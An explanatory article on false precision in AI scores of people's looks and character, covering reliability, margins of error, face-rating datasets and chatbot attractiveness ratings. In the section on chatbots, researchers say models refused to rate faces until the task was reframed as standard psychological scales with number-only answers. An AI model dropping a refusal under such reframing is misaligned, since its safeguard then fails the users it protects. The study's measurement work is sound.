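# How false numerical precision in AI judgments of people shapes user trust

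## When is a score about a person a measurement?

False numerical precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence behind it allows. Apps and chatbots do this when they use a photograph, a recording or a piece of writing to give someone an exact-looking score for looks, personality, mood, intelligence or suitability for a job, often with no valid measurement behind it. How far anyone should believe such a score depends on whether it measures something about the person.

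Suppose a fifteen-year-old uploads a selfie to a face-scoring app and gets 6.3 out of 10. He may conclude that he looks slightly better than a friend who got 6.2, and expect another 6.3 if he tries again tomorrow. He will probably also assume that he has a certain amount of attractiveness, that a selfie shows it, and that the app measured it. Any of these beliefs could be wrong, and the decimal point isn't evidence for any of them.

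The boy is invented, but scores like his are common. In *Your Face Is Not a Math Problem*, Dayan, a Chicago facial plastic surgeon, describes giving an AI attractiveness scanner a selfie he took after a long day of operating. He got 6.9 out of 10 overall, with 8.6 for smile, expression and warmth and 5.2 for his hairline. The app's written report added that attractiveness depends partly on movement and presence, which a still photo cannot capture. The app therefore scored him to one decimal place on a quality that, according to its own report, the photo showed only in part.

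### How common face scores have become

In 2026, several dozen AI-powered apps and websites claimed to evaluate people's looks, according to *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of a company that sells beauty advice. Some had passed 7 million downloads by 2024. Downloads overstate regular use. AppGoblin's *LooksMax Face Rating AI-LooxUP* estimates that one such app has 3.5 million installs but only about 196,000 monthly users, and that new installs are falling.

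Fortune (2024) called Umax the most popular app of its kind and said it runs partly on OpenAI's technology. eSafety's *Umax*, a guide page from Australia's online safety regulator, lists separate scores for skin quality, eye shape, nose shape, face shape, jawline and upper jaw, all based on the app's own parameters. Umax's stated minimum age is 18.

People also ask general chatbots to rate their faces. VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You’ll Regret It* reported that LooksmaxxingGPT, a custom version of ChatGPT built by an independent developer to rate faces, had held more than 700,000 conversations. ("Looksmaxxing" is internet slang for making oneself as attractive as possible.) The potential audience is much larger. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots. In a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, Common Sense Media (2026) found that 86%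 use AI and that more than half of those users had asked it for advice about their health or body. These figures don't separate out requests for face scores, so the number of young people who have asked for one is uncertain.

On the App Store, *Youmax* advertises a "precise AI Beauty Score" and *Umax AI* advertises an "accurate AI-powered rating". A score can be precise without being accurate, and vice versa, though the two claims sound alike.

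### What the terms mean

Precision is how finely a number is stated, so 7.34 is more precise than "about 7". Accuracy is how close a number is to the true value, if there is one. If a man weighs 68 kilograms, a friend who guesses "about 70" is more accurate than a scale that shows 71.42, even though the scale is more precise.

Engineers often use the word "precision" for the agreement between repeated readings. Psychologists call this reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same person the same score. They usually express it as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that all the differences between people's scores would reappear if the test were repeated, and 0 means that the differences are pure noise.

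A construct is the trait a score is meant to measure, such as trustworthiness or intelligence. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of that construct for the intended use. The use matters because a score can be valid for one purpose but not another. For example, a reading test may be valid for deciding which nine-year-olds need help with reading but useless for deciding which are kind.

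People can easily mistake reliability for validity, because a score that stays steady looks like a measurement. FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* tells users that its face score is not an objective measure of a person, but also that uploading several photos will make it "more objective". Several photos should make the score steadier, since one odd shadow then counts for less, but they don't change what it measures.

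### Three faults that a decimal point can hide

The mildest fault, which rounding fixes, is reporting a valid measurement with too many digits. By the usual convention in science, a figure of 6.3 implies a value between 6.25 and 6.35, so each extra digit implies an error ten times smaller. Software can add digits through arithmetic alone. If an app averages three part-scores of 6, 6 and 7, it gets 6.333, although nobody has measured anything to a thousandth of a point.

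A more serious problem is instability, where the score changes when someone repeats the test. Chatbots are prone to it because they generate answers partly at random. Grandas and colleagues repeatedly sent the same 102 face photographs to four models, in separate calls, asking for an attractiveness rating from 1 to 7. In their pilot runs, the reliability of a single run was 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.79 for GPT-5.3, 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 0.32 for Grok 4.20. In an earlier study by Kramer (2025), ChatGPT's first and second ratings of faces correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for human raters, according to PsyPost.

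Those tests held the photograph fixed, which makes consistent scores easier to get than in ordinary use, where a user who wants to check a score will more likely take another selfie. VICE recounts that when a Business Insider reporter tried LooksmaxxingGPT, a photo with no makeup and an odd smile earned a 5, while one with lipstick and better lighting raised the reporter to "High-Tier Becky", one of the bot's grades for women. This is only one anecdote, but it points to a source of error that repeated runs on a single image cannot detect. There is little evidence on the reliability of the commercial apps. *Artificial intelligence for facial attractiveness assessment in orthodontics* describes it as variable, but the studies it cites compare app scores with other people's ratings or with users' ratings of themselves, which does not show whether an app gives the same face the same score twice.

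The most serious fault a score can have is that it isn't based on a valid measurement. Sometimes nobody has defined the trait. A face-scoring app gave a 21-year-old writing in The Sunday Telegraph 89 overall and 58 out of 100 for "femininity", which lowered her confidence even though she had expected something similar. It is hard to say what 58 units of femininity would be, or what observation could show that the right answer was 71. In other cases the trait is clear enough, but no evidence shows that the input reveals it. Rounding fixes neither problem. "About 60" for femininity is no better supported than 58, so false precision includes any number given where nothing was measured, even a round one.

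### How much error a score carries

Psychologists have a standard way to turn reliability into a margin of error. They treat each observed score as the sum of a stable part and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the stable part, the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, or SD) is the variance of the stable parts plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the stable share of the total. The error share is therefore 1 − reliability, the error variance is SD² × (1 − reliability), and its square root is the standard error of measurement:

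standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If a hypothetical app's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 across its users and a reliability of 0.60, the standard error is 1.5 × √0.40, or about 0.95. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 points. A score of 7.3 then has a 95% band from about 5.4 to 9.2.

The same figures can be used to test whether one user did better than another. The error in the difference between two scores is √2 times the error in either score, or about 1.34 points. Two users' scores would have to differ by about 2.6 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The boy with 6.3 has no reason to think he did better than his friend with 6.2, and a friend with 7.3 has little more reason to think he did better than the boy.

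The formula can also be used to work out how many digits of a score are justified. The app's reliability would have to be about 0.9997 for the first decimal place to be precise to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. Even a whole number, precise to within half a point, would need a reliability of about 0.97. The chatbots in the Grandas study fall well short of that. Combining each model's single-run reliability with the spread of its ratings gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.6 points either way for Claude and 1.4 for Grok, on a scale that spans only six points.

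The formula shows where to round a score, which removes surplus digits, and how far the score could move if the rating were repeated. A developer can reduce that instability by averaging several runs. Grandas and colleagues calculated that Claude's and GPT's ratings would each reach a reliability of 0.95 with six runs, while Gemini's would need nine and Grok's 41.

The margin of error cannot show whether a score measures the trait at all, because its formula uses only the spread of the scores and their agreement with one another. The stable part of a score, which textbooks call the "true score", is the average that the same procedure would give over endless repeats, whatever that procedure measures. An app could compute "honesty" from the height of the forehead in a photo. Its results would barely change from one run to the next, so its reliability might be 0.99. With an SD of 1.5, the standard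 error would be 0.15, and a score of 7.3 would have a band from 7.0 to 7.6. The user would see a narrow, correctly calculated margin of error around a number that has nothing to do with honesty. The formula also fails to detect constant bias. If an app adds a point to every score, the bands stay the same width but are all a point too high.

### Four scores compared

A clinical thermometer reading of 38.2 °C is a measurement because physics defines temperature, the reading can be checked against a reference instrument, and a second reading will be close to the first. If the thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree, 38.2 is a fair report, but 38.2174 would include three digits beyond its accuracy. Validity still depends on how the reading is used, since it is good evidence of a fever but poor evidence of the cause.

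A rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each, defines in advance what an essay mark should measure, such as a clear argument with relevant evidence in a sensible order. There is no reference instrument to check the mark against. If one marker gives an essay 13 out of 20 and another gives it 16, the average, 14.5, looks more precise than either mark, but their disagreement is a reason for less confidence in the last digit. More markers and better training would reduce this uncertainty. The mark can be a reasonable measure of how well the essay meets the rubric, but using it to measure the writer's intelligence would require a different kind of evidence.

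A score for a face's attractiveness can in principle be a measurement if it estimates the average rating that a certain group of people would give the photo. Researchers can collect those ratings, and the average settles down with enough raters, although how developers gather and label the ratings affects what their systems learn. "How attractive he is" has no such definition if the group of raters is unspecified. Grandas and colleagues cite two earlier studies that attribute about 60% of the variation in ratings to shared taste and about 40% to individual taste. Among the 2,513 human raters they analysed, two people's ratings correlated at only 0.35 on average, though noise in each single rating also lowers this figure.

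That spread matters to the boy because he probably cares less about a large panel's average than about what particular people at his school think. Based on the same study's figures for human raters, a single stranger's rating used as the measurement would have a 95% margin of roughly 2.6 points either way, which covers most of the seven-point scale. A face score can therefore estimate a crowd's average fairly well but predict very poorly how the next person he meets would rate him.

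An honesty score read from a photograph fails for a different reason. One could define honesty by how often a person tells the truth when a lie would benefit them, but we lack evidence that a still picture of a face reveals it. Such a score could mislead people because it might still be reliable. People form impressions of trustworthiness from faces quickly and with little effort, and the review *Face evaluation* (2025) calls these judgments remarkably consistent over time. Machines can pick up the same impressions. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compared human ratings of 1,004 face images on 34 attributes with the output of CLIP models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. The models had learned people's impressions even of unobservable traits such as trustworthiness, and how well they had learned an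 impression depended strongly on how much the human raters agreed about it.

Agreement of this sort would let a developer correctly report that an honesty score is repeatable and matches human judgment. But both statements would describe what people think when they look at the face, and people may agree because they share a stereotype rather than an insight. To show that the score measures honesty, someone would have to compare it with a record of conduct, such as who returned an overpayment when nobody was checking. Without that comparison, the valid answer to "how honest is this person?" is that the photo does not show it. Answers of 7.3, "about 7" and "between 5 and 9" are all false precision.

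### Trust and reliance

How much trust a score deserves is a separate question from how users respond to it. Trust is a user's belief that a system's output can be depended on. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as changing an answer to match it. The boy trusts the app if he thinks that 6.3 is about right. He relies on it if he buys the skin cream it recommends or stops posting photos of himself, and he could do either even while telling his friends that the app is no good.

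Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguish trust as an attitude from trusting behaviour. They separate both from trustworthiness, which they divide into the qualities a system has and the qualities people perceive in it. People can perceive qualities that a system lacks, because they form impressions of machines, as they do of each other, from limited cues. A number may be one such cue. The psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell argues in The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) that a person's remark that someone is unattractive may pass as an opinion, while a "4" from an AI can feel like the result of scientific analysis. Her argument is not an experimental finding, and the article notes that no direct research yet shows that AI beauty ratings cause harmful behaviour.

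People may rely on AI less or more than their stated trust suggests. Everett and colleagues point to many cases in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their own judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. Asking people whether they believe a face score is therefore a weak test of how much it will influence them.

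## Where do face-scoring systems get their numbers?

A purpose-built face-scoring system typically predicts the average rating that a panel of people would give a photograph. Its developers ask the panel to rate a collection of photographs, then train a neural network to predict each photograph's average rating from the image. When a user uploads a selfie, the app runs the network and displays the prediction as a score.

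The face-scoring system FaceAnalysis displays a sample result of "8.0 / 10" and tells users that its model learned from thousands of photos rated by 60 people. It does not identify the raters or the photos. Researchers have described similar datasets in more detail, including one that also had 60 raters, and their descriptions show how raters' opinions are converted into decimal scores.

### From photograph to decimal

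*SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin et al., 2018) describes a dataset built at South China University of Technology to train and compare face-scoring systems. It contains 5,500 front-facing photos of people aged 15 to 60 with neutral expressions, mostly from the internet. There are 4,000 Asian faces and 1,500 Caucasian faces, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 rated the attractiveness of every face from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest. About a tenth of the faces appeared twice to check consistency, and volunteers whose repeat ratings matched poorly had to rate again.

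The team then averaged the 60 ratings of each face and called the result the "ground-truth", the usual machine-learning term for the answer a model should learn to reproduce, whether or not that answer is objectively true. Liang and colleagues write that an absolute definition of facial beauty "remains elusive" and describe their goal as matching human perception. Averaging also adds decimal places, so a face can score 3.417 even though every volunteer answered in whole numbers.

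During training, software compares the network's predictions with the panel's averages and adjusts the network to shrink the gap. Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, used a version whose last step fits on one line:

predicted rating = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

Each z is one of 512 numbers that describe the face, and each w is a weight chosen to make the predictions fit the average ratings. The result can take any value, such as 3.41729, and the developer decides how many decimal places to show.

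Liang and colleagues tested three networks on photos not used in training. The best network's predictions correlated at 0.90 with the panel's averages and differed from them by 0.23 points on average. An older method, which used 18 ratios between points on the face, had a correlation of 0.67. The networks evidently use more than facial proportions, but some of that extra information may not be about the face. FaceAnalysis acknowledges that lighting, pose and image quality can affect its scores.

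If the raters used a five-point scale and the app shows scores out of 10, the developer also has to stretch the scale. Mapping 1–5 onto 1–10 multiplies every difference by 2.25. A predicted rating of 4.11 would become 8.0, and an average error of 0.23 would become about 0.5, which is five times the 0.1 step between displayed scores.

### Who rated the faces, and how well they agreed

Psychologists built the other main datasets for experiments on how people see faces. For *The Chicago face database*, Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink (2015) photographed volunteers in grey T-shirts under fixed lighting and edited out earrings, piercings and facial hair. Raters judged the faces for attractiveness, trustworthiness, threat and other qualities. DeBruine and Jones (2017) published the Face Research Lab London Set, portraits taken in London in April 2012. The R Documentation page *Attractiveness ratings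 of faces* lists 256,326 ratings for the set, one from each rater for each face. For the One Million Impressions dataset, Peterson and colleagues used a neural network to generate realistic faces of people who do not exist. Their raters judged 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to "smart", "trustworthy" and "believes in god".

| Dataset | Faces | Raters | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
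| SCUT-FBP5500 | 5,500 photos | 60 volunteers aged 18–27 | 1–5 | Correlation of 0.77 across all raters and faces |
| Chicago Face Database, first release | 158 Black and White adults aged 18–40 | 1,087 people, average age 27, who each rated 10 or 15 faces | 1–7 | Reliability of the average rating from about 0.90 to above 0.99 |
| London Set | 102 adults | 2,513 people aged 17–90 | 1–7 | 0.35 between two raters and 0.59 between one rater and the average of the rest, as Grandas and colleagues calculated |
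| One Million Impressions | 1,004 synthetic faces | 4,157 online participants, average age 39, about 71% White; at least 30 for each face and attribute | 100-point slider | Correlation between the averages of two random halves of the raters, squared, for each attribute |

The agreement figures in the table are not comparable. The Chicago figures describe how reliable the average of a large panel is, while the 0.35 for the London Set describes how well two individual raters agree. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, warn that readers often mistake the first kind of figure for the second. The standard formula shows how far apart they can be. If k people rate the faces and the average correlation between two of them is r, then

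reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When the average correlation between raters (r) is only 0.10, the mean rating from a panel of 80 has a reliability of 0.90. With r at 0.35, as in the London Set, a panel of 60 would reach 0.97. A developer could correctly advertise 0.97 even though individual raters often disagreed with each other. Ma and colleagues caution that their large number of raters probably inflated their own reliabilities.

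Liang and colleagues offer another sign of agreement that is weaker than it looks. Only 0.3% to 0.4% of ratings were more than two points away from a face's average, which they took as evidence of reliability. But on a scale from 1 to 5, no rating can be more than two points away from an average of 3, so a face with that average would pass this check even if half the panel gave it 1 and the other half gave it 5.

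The same number can also mean different things for different faces. Ma and colleagues told their raters to judge each person against others of the same race and gender. Liang and colleagues had their volunteers rate Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men separately, so the volunteers may have used a different standard for each group. A 3.4 for a Caucasian man and a 3.4 for an Asian woman therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the volunteers found them equally attractive. FaceAnalysis scores everyone on the same ten-point scale, despite its instruction to users not to compare people across demographic groups.

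Even the middle of a scale can mislead. The London raters scored faces from 1, "much less attractive than average", to 7, "much more attractive than average", so an average face would naturally get a 4, but their average rating was 3.02. A person who scored 3 out of 7 might feel insulted by a result that was typical for the set.

The datasets' makers make more modest claims about these numbers than many users would assume. Ma and colleagues present their ratings as information about how people perceive the faces, to help researchers choose photos for experiments. Peterson and colleagues say their model predicts the impressions of a mostly White, North American population. Both teams' licences bar commercial use of the data.

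### What a panel's average can predict

Suppose 60 people rate a photo on a five-point scale, and their ratings average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average is 0.8 / √60, or about 0.10, so the 95% margin of error is about 0.2 points either way. If the developers could ask everyone like their raters, the average would probably fall between 2.8 and 3.2.

The margin for one new viewer is much wider, because that person's rating varies as much as any panel member's did. Its standard deviation around the panel's average is 0.8 × √(1 + 1/60), or about 0.81, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.6 points. The new viewer could easily give the photo anything from 1.4 to 4.6, which is most of the scale. (The calculation treats the ratings as a bell curve, so it is only approximate for a scale with five steps.)

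More raters would improve only the first of these margins. With 6,000 raters, the developers would know the average to within 0.02 and could justify another decimal place, but the margin for a new viewer would still be 1.6. A better network would hardly help either. The best one Liang and colleagues tested had a typical error of about 0.30, by a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Combining this error with the spread among viewers gives a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 0.3²), or 0.85, and a margin for a new viewer of about 1.7, compared with 1.6 for a perfect network.

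The 0.8 is invented but not far from the real figures. In SCUT-FBP5500, the standard deviation of the ratings for a single face was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. That gives a margin of about 1.2 to 1.4 points for a new viewer, on a scale four points wide.

An average also doesn't show how much the panel agreed. If all 60 raters give one face a 3, while 30 of them give another face a 1 and the other 30 give it a 5, both faces average 3.0. An app that predicted the averages perfectly would show the same score for both, even though the next viewer would probably give the first face a 3 and the second a 1 or a 5.

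Such a complete split must be rare. Grandas and colleagues cite research showing that people agree most about very attractive and very unattractive faces, and the ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 vary too little for many panels to have split this way. But milder disagreement is common enough to matter. If 20 raters choose 2, 20 choose 3 and 20 choose 4, the standard deviation is about 0.8, as in the example above, and only a third of the panel chose the average score.

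Developers could show users how much the raters disagreed. SCUT-FBP5500 includes both the average and the distribution of ratings for each face, and Liang and colleagues suggest using the individual ratings to build personalised predictions. An app trained on this data could show a user how many of the 60 raters would probably have chosen each number.

### How much taste people share

When two people rate a face differently, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have answered carelessly. Researchers separate these explanations by having people rate the same faces twice. They count disagreement that recurs as a stable difference between the raters and the rest as noise.

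Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method with 95 women, who rated 100 male faces from 1 to 7 in two sessions a week apart. About half were told to follow their own taste and the rest to judge what others would like. For the women following their own taste, differences between the faces that all the raters saw alike had a variance of 1.179. Differences in which faces each woman preferred had a variance of 0.677. The share of individual taste is

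0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179) = 0.36

Some women also gave higher ratings than others across the board. If this counts as taste rather than a habit of using the scale, the individual share rises to 0.44. Leder and colleagues summarise the result as 40% individual taste, which leaves about 60% shared. This split covers only the stable part of the ratings and excludes the 18% of total variance that was error.

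Grandas and colleagues attribute the 60–40 split to this study and an earlier one by Johannes Hönekopp (2006), who developed the method. But Leder and colleagues and Kramer and colleagues report that Hönekopp found roughly equal shares. Kramer and colleagues give his figure for individual taste as 0.49 and found 0.31 for unfamiliar faces in their own study, although only ten people rated attractiveness. Medical News Today reports that Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and their team estimated about 50% agreement and 50% disagreement after more than 35,000 people visited their online test. The individual share in these studies ranges from about 30% to 50%, and 40% is a reasonable middle figure.

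Some of the variation probably comes from the choice of faces. Kramer and colleagues used photos of people aged roughly 20 to 70, and they suggest that their student raters agreed partly because they all found older faces less attractive. Hönekopp's photos showed people aged only 16 to 37. The more the faces differ in obvious ways, the larger the shared part becomes. The fifteen-year-old with a 6.3 is likely to compare himself with classmates his own age, and among them individual taste may count for more than the 60–40 split suggests.

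The women who judged what others would like gave the faces an average of 3.79, compared with 2.97 from the women who followed their own taste. The two groups' average ratings of the faces correlated at 0.98, so they ranked the faces almost identically. A developer who asked raters what others would like, instead of what they liked themselves, would therefore give nearly everyone a higher score.

### Whose opinion an attractiveness score predicts

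A developer can reasonably argue that the score still has meaning, because attractiveness consists in how people respond to a face and there is no hidden quantity for the panel to get wrong. If the app claims only to predict a panel's average opinion, a correlation of 0.90 on new photos is good evidence that it does. The average also helps predict what an individual will think. In the London Set, one person's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average of everyone else's.

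If a system like the one Liang and colleagues tested gives a photo 3.3 out of 5, this defence supports only the claim that volunteers aged 18 to 27 would probably rate the photo 3.3 on average, give or take 0.6. Even that assumes the photo resembles the ones in the dataset. Liang and colleagues tested their networks on photos from the same collection, rated by the same 60 people, so their result does not show how well a network would predict another panel's opinion of a selfie. FaceAnalysis warns that studio portraits, filters and retouching can distort its scores, because its model was trained only on natural, bare-faced photos.

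The FAQ on the FaceAnalysis site describes the score as an estimate for one photo based on shared patterns in people's ratings, which is close to what the evidence supports. Users are likely to read more into the number. A boy who scores 6.3 may take it as a fact about his face, when it depends on the raters, the photo and the wording of the question. He may also take it as a prediction of how a particular classmate sees him, but the margin of error for that is several times wider.

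### An impression of character is not the character

The developer's argument fails for traits such as trustworthiness and competence. As with honesty, raters can agree about how a man looks and still be wrong about how he behaves. A network that perfectly predicted their average rating would reproduce those mistakes.

The 1,004 faces in the One Million Impressions data don't belong to real people, so their scores for trustworthiness and smartness can't be right or wrong about anyone. For most of the attributes that raters judged, the model could still explain between half and four-fifths of the differences in average ratings between faces. Peterson and colleagues (2022) warn on the data's download page, *One Million Impressions*, that the ratings have "no necessary correspondence to the actual identities, attitudes, or competencies" of the people whom the images resemble. They say the ratings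 reflect biases and stereotypes that the raters share.

Peterson and colleagues also gave the raters no definitions, so the raters had to decide for themselves what the words meant. In this dataset, ratings of smartness had almost no correlation with ratings of attractiveness (0.01), whereas earlier studies had found correlations as high as 0.8. The inclusion of children's faces explains part of the difference. An app's "intelligence" score would therefore depend on which faces its developers used, regardless of whether the score measured intelligence.

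People's average impressions of faces are stable. The review *Face evaluation* reports that average trustworthiness ratings of the same faces, collected from different people more than ten years apart, correlated at 0.88. Between 11 world regions, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. Fiala et al. (2026), in *Self-reported social media use does not affect cross-cultural consensus in first impressions*, also found very good agreement across populations about attractiveness and trustworthiness, though less about dominance. According to Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015), even children aged three and four agree about as much as adults do.

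Individuals disagree a great deal about faces, even though the average ratings are stable. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017) analysed about 700,000 ratings of faces by some 7,000 people in *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics*. They found that who was judging mattered more for judgments of character than for judgments of appearance. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (Albohn, Martinez and Todorov, 2024) found that shared perceptions explained most of the stable variation in ratings of masculinity, but individual differences explained most of it in ratings of trustworthiness.

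Estimates of the shared part of trustworthiness ratings differ widely. *Face evaluation* puts it below 10%, while Kramer and colleagues estimated 59% for unfamiliar faces. Some of the gap may come from the method. The review counts a rater's general tendency to give high or low scores as an individual difference, while the 59% estimate excludes it. Kramer and colleagues also had only ten raters for the trait. By either estimate, an average trustworthiness score omits a large part of how individuals see the face, and it does not measure how trustworthy the person actually is.

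Much of the shared impression seems to come from expression. *Face evaluation* describes models built from ratings of emotionally neutral faces. When researchers exaggerated the features that made these faces look untrustworthy, the faces began to look angry. Exaggerating the opposite features made them look happy. A man whose mouth turns down slightly at rest could therefore get a low trustworthiness score.

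Peterson and colleagues also edited pictures of faces to raise or lower one perceived attribute by half a standard deviation, in 20 experiments with about 1,000 participants. Ratings of trustworthiness and smartness shifted in the intended direction, including when the pictures started as photos of real people. Edits that made a face look smarter sometimes added glasses. Adding glasses to a photo doesn't change the person's intelligence, so any resulting rise in the score reflects something else.

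Faces may still contain some information about character. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that quick judgments of faces correlate with personality, and Kramer and colleagues say there is evidence of accuracy for trustworthiness and dominance, typically at low levels. Peterson and colleagues call such inferences generally inaccurate. Sutherland and Young (2022) conclude that impressions of traits from faces have "at best only limited accuracy", which makes their everyday use problematic. None of these researchers suggests that a photo shows much about one person's character.

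A weak correlation would do little to justify an individual score. Suppose that how trustworthy people look correlates at 0.2 with how honestly they behave. Looks would then account for 0.2², or 4%, of the differences in honesty. If both follow a bell curve, someone whose face looks more trustworthy than about 84% of faces would have a 58% chance of being more honest than average, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen person. An app that printed "trustworthiness: 8.4" for this person would imply far more knowledge than that.

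Impressions can still predict outcomes that depend on other people's impressions. Kramer and colleagues describe research in which Japanese and American participants judged the faces of political candidates from each other's countries, and their judgments predicted the election results. A competence score that matched such judgments might be a valid but rough predictor of votes, because voters react to faces too. An employer who used the same score to choose an accountant would learn which applicant looked competent to strangers, but would still need to assess the applicants' accounting skills.

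## What do chatbots' scores of people track?

A general-purpose chatbot ranks faces by attractiveness much as people do, but gives higher scores. Its personality scores range from moderately informative to useless, depending on the text and on how developers prepared the model. There is no evidence that a chatbot can score honesty from a face or IQ from a chat.

### How a chatbot writes "7.8"

A network built to score faces calculates its score with weights that developers fitted to a panel's average ratings. A chatbot writes its score as text, one token at a time. A token is typically a word, part of a word or a few characters. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt, any image and the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To produce "7.8", it might pick "7", then a decimal point, then "8".

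Suppose a user uploads a selfie and asks for a whole number out of 10, and the model gives "6" a probability of 20%, "7" 50% and "8" 30%. The average over many repeats would be

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

with a standard deviation of 0.7. The user sees only one draw, which could easily be a 6 or an 8. Asking for a decimal place adds another draw of the same kind, and nothing in the procedure makes the extra digit correspond to a tenth of a point of anything.

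Developers can make the scores steadier by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, the chance of a 7 rises from 50% to 66%, and as T approaches 0 the model almost always writes 7. This makes the score highly repeatable but gives the model no more information about the face.

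The probabilities come from training. Companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models, but Grandas and colleagues describe the usual method from research on open ones. Developers train a model on hundreds of millions to billions of images paired with text from the internet, so it learns which words tend to accompany which kinds of face. Much of the text is in English, and many of the images show celebrities or stock-photo models. Developers then use human feedback to make the model more likely to give answers that people approve of. Some of the text may contain ratings of faces, but the chatbot doesn't predict the average rating of any identifiable panel, and no fixed scale makes a 7 mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

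### Chatbots rank faces much as people do

To compare chatbots with people, Grandas and colleagues had Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok rate the 102 portraits in the London Set on the same seven-point scale that its 2,513 human raters had used. The exact question the human raters saw is unavailable, so the team borrowed wording from another study by the same laboratory.

Some models refused to rate faces in pilot tests. One replied, "I can't provide attractiveness ratings of people's faces", and called such evaluations potentially harmful. The team then added an instruction that described the task as rating faces on standard psychological scales and told the models to respond only with a number. After that, there were 10 refusals in 6,324 requests, all by Claude. To get stable scores, the team averaged the results of 6 to 41 runs per model.

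All five authors work for Qoves, the beauty-advice company that funded the study, and four hold equity in it. Qoves could benefit from a finding that free chatbots flatter people. However, the team registered its analysis plan before collecting data, used public photographs and released its analysis scripts, so other researchers can check the results.

The study used two measures of agreement. Spearman's ρ (rho) compares rankings. It is 1 if two judges put the faces in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. It ignores the level of the scores, so adding two points to every face leaves it unchanged. The intraclass correlation (ICC) also counts differences in level as disagreement. For two judges,

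ICC = F / (F + J + E)

where F is the variance between faces, J is the variance that arises because one judge scores higher overall, and E is the remaining disagreement. Suppose a model's scores match a person's perfectly except that every one is 1.7 points higher. Then ρ is 1. But if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 across faces, F is 0.64, J is 1.7² / 2, or about 1.45, and E is 0, so the ICC is only 0.31.

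The chatbots' results show a similar gap between ranking and level:

| Judge | Average rating | ρ with the human average | ρ with one human rater | ICC with one human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, GPT and Gemini | 4.41–4.69 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.43–0.46 | at most 0.19 |
| Grok | 5.21 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| A human rater | 3.02 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

Claude, GPT and Gemini reproduced the human ranking better than a typical human rater did. Averaging over runs gave them an advantage, though, because each person rated each face only once. A user who asks a chatbot once also gets a single, noisier rating. We can estimate the correlation for one run by multiplying the averaged scores' correlation by the square root of the ratio of single-run to averaged reliability. For Claude and GPT, this gives 0.75 × √(0.79 / 0.95), or about 0.68, which is still higher than the typical human's 0.59.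 For Grok, it gives about 0.34.

Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, found weaker agreement between ChatGPT and people using single ratings than using pairs of faces. According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*, ChatGPT and 63 people rated 40 White faces from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the human average and 0.36 with individual raters. Its own first and second ratings correlated at only 0.64. In the pair test, ChatGPT agreed with people on more than 85% of 360 pairs, but each pair combined a face that people had rated very high on a trait with one they had rated very low. Most users fall between these extremes, where the choice is harder.

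Dedicated rating websites also appear to rank faces much as people do but score them higher. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Focus Group Rating of Facial Attractiveness*, Goshtasbi, Hakimi and Wong compared five websites' ratings of 40 AI-generated faces of white women with those of a human focus group. Grandas and colleagues, who describe the focus group as surgical residents, report that the websites' scores correlated strongly with the residents' ratings on average but were consistently higher. The study used no real or male faces, so the result may not apply to a teenage boy's selfie.

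A second chatbot is a poor check on the first. Claude, GPT and Gemini agreed much more with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.67 to 0.81) than with individual people (at most 0.19). Someone who gets a high score from Claude and asks Gemini for a second opinion will probably get another high score, because the two models share much of their error.

### Why the scores run high

On average, the models rated the faces 1.4 to 2.2 points higher than people did. None gave any face a 1, and only Grok gave any a 7. If we stretch the seven-point scale to run from 1 to 10, the average London face gets about 4.0 from people, 6.1 from GPT, 6.3 from Claude and 7.3 from Grok. The fifteen-year-old's 6.3 would match Claude's average score for these faces, if he had used Claude and it treated a ten-point scale the same way.

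The models' scores are higher than people's ratings, but not necessarily higher than a true value. The scale's midpoint of 4 stands for an average face, and GPT's mean of 4.41 is closer to it than the human mean of 3.02. Grandas and colleagues suggest that the models' standard for "average" may differ from people's. The models' training images include many unposed and unevenly lit faces, so the neat London portraits may look better than average.

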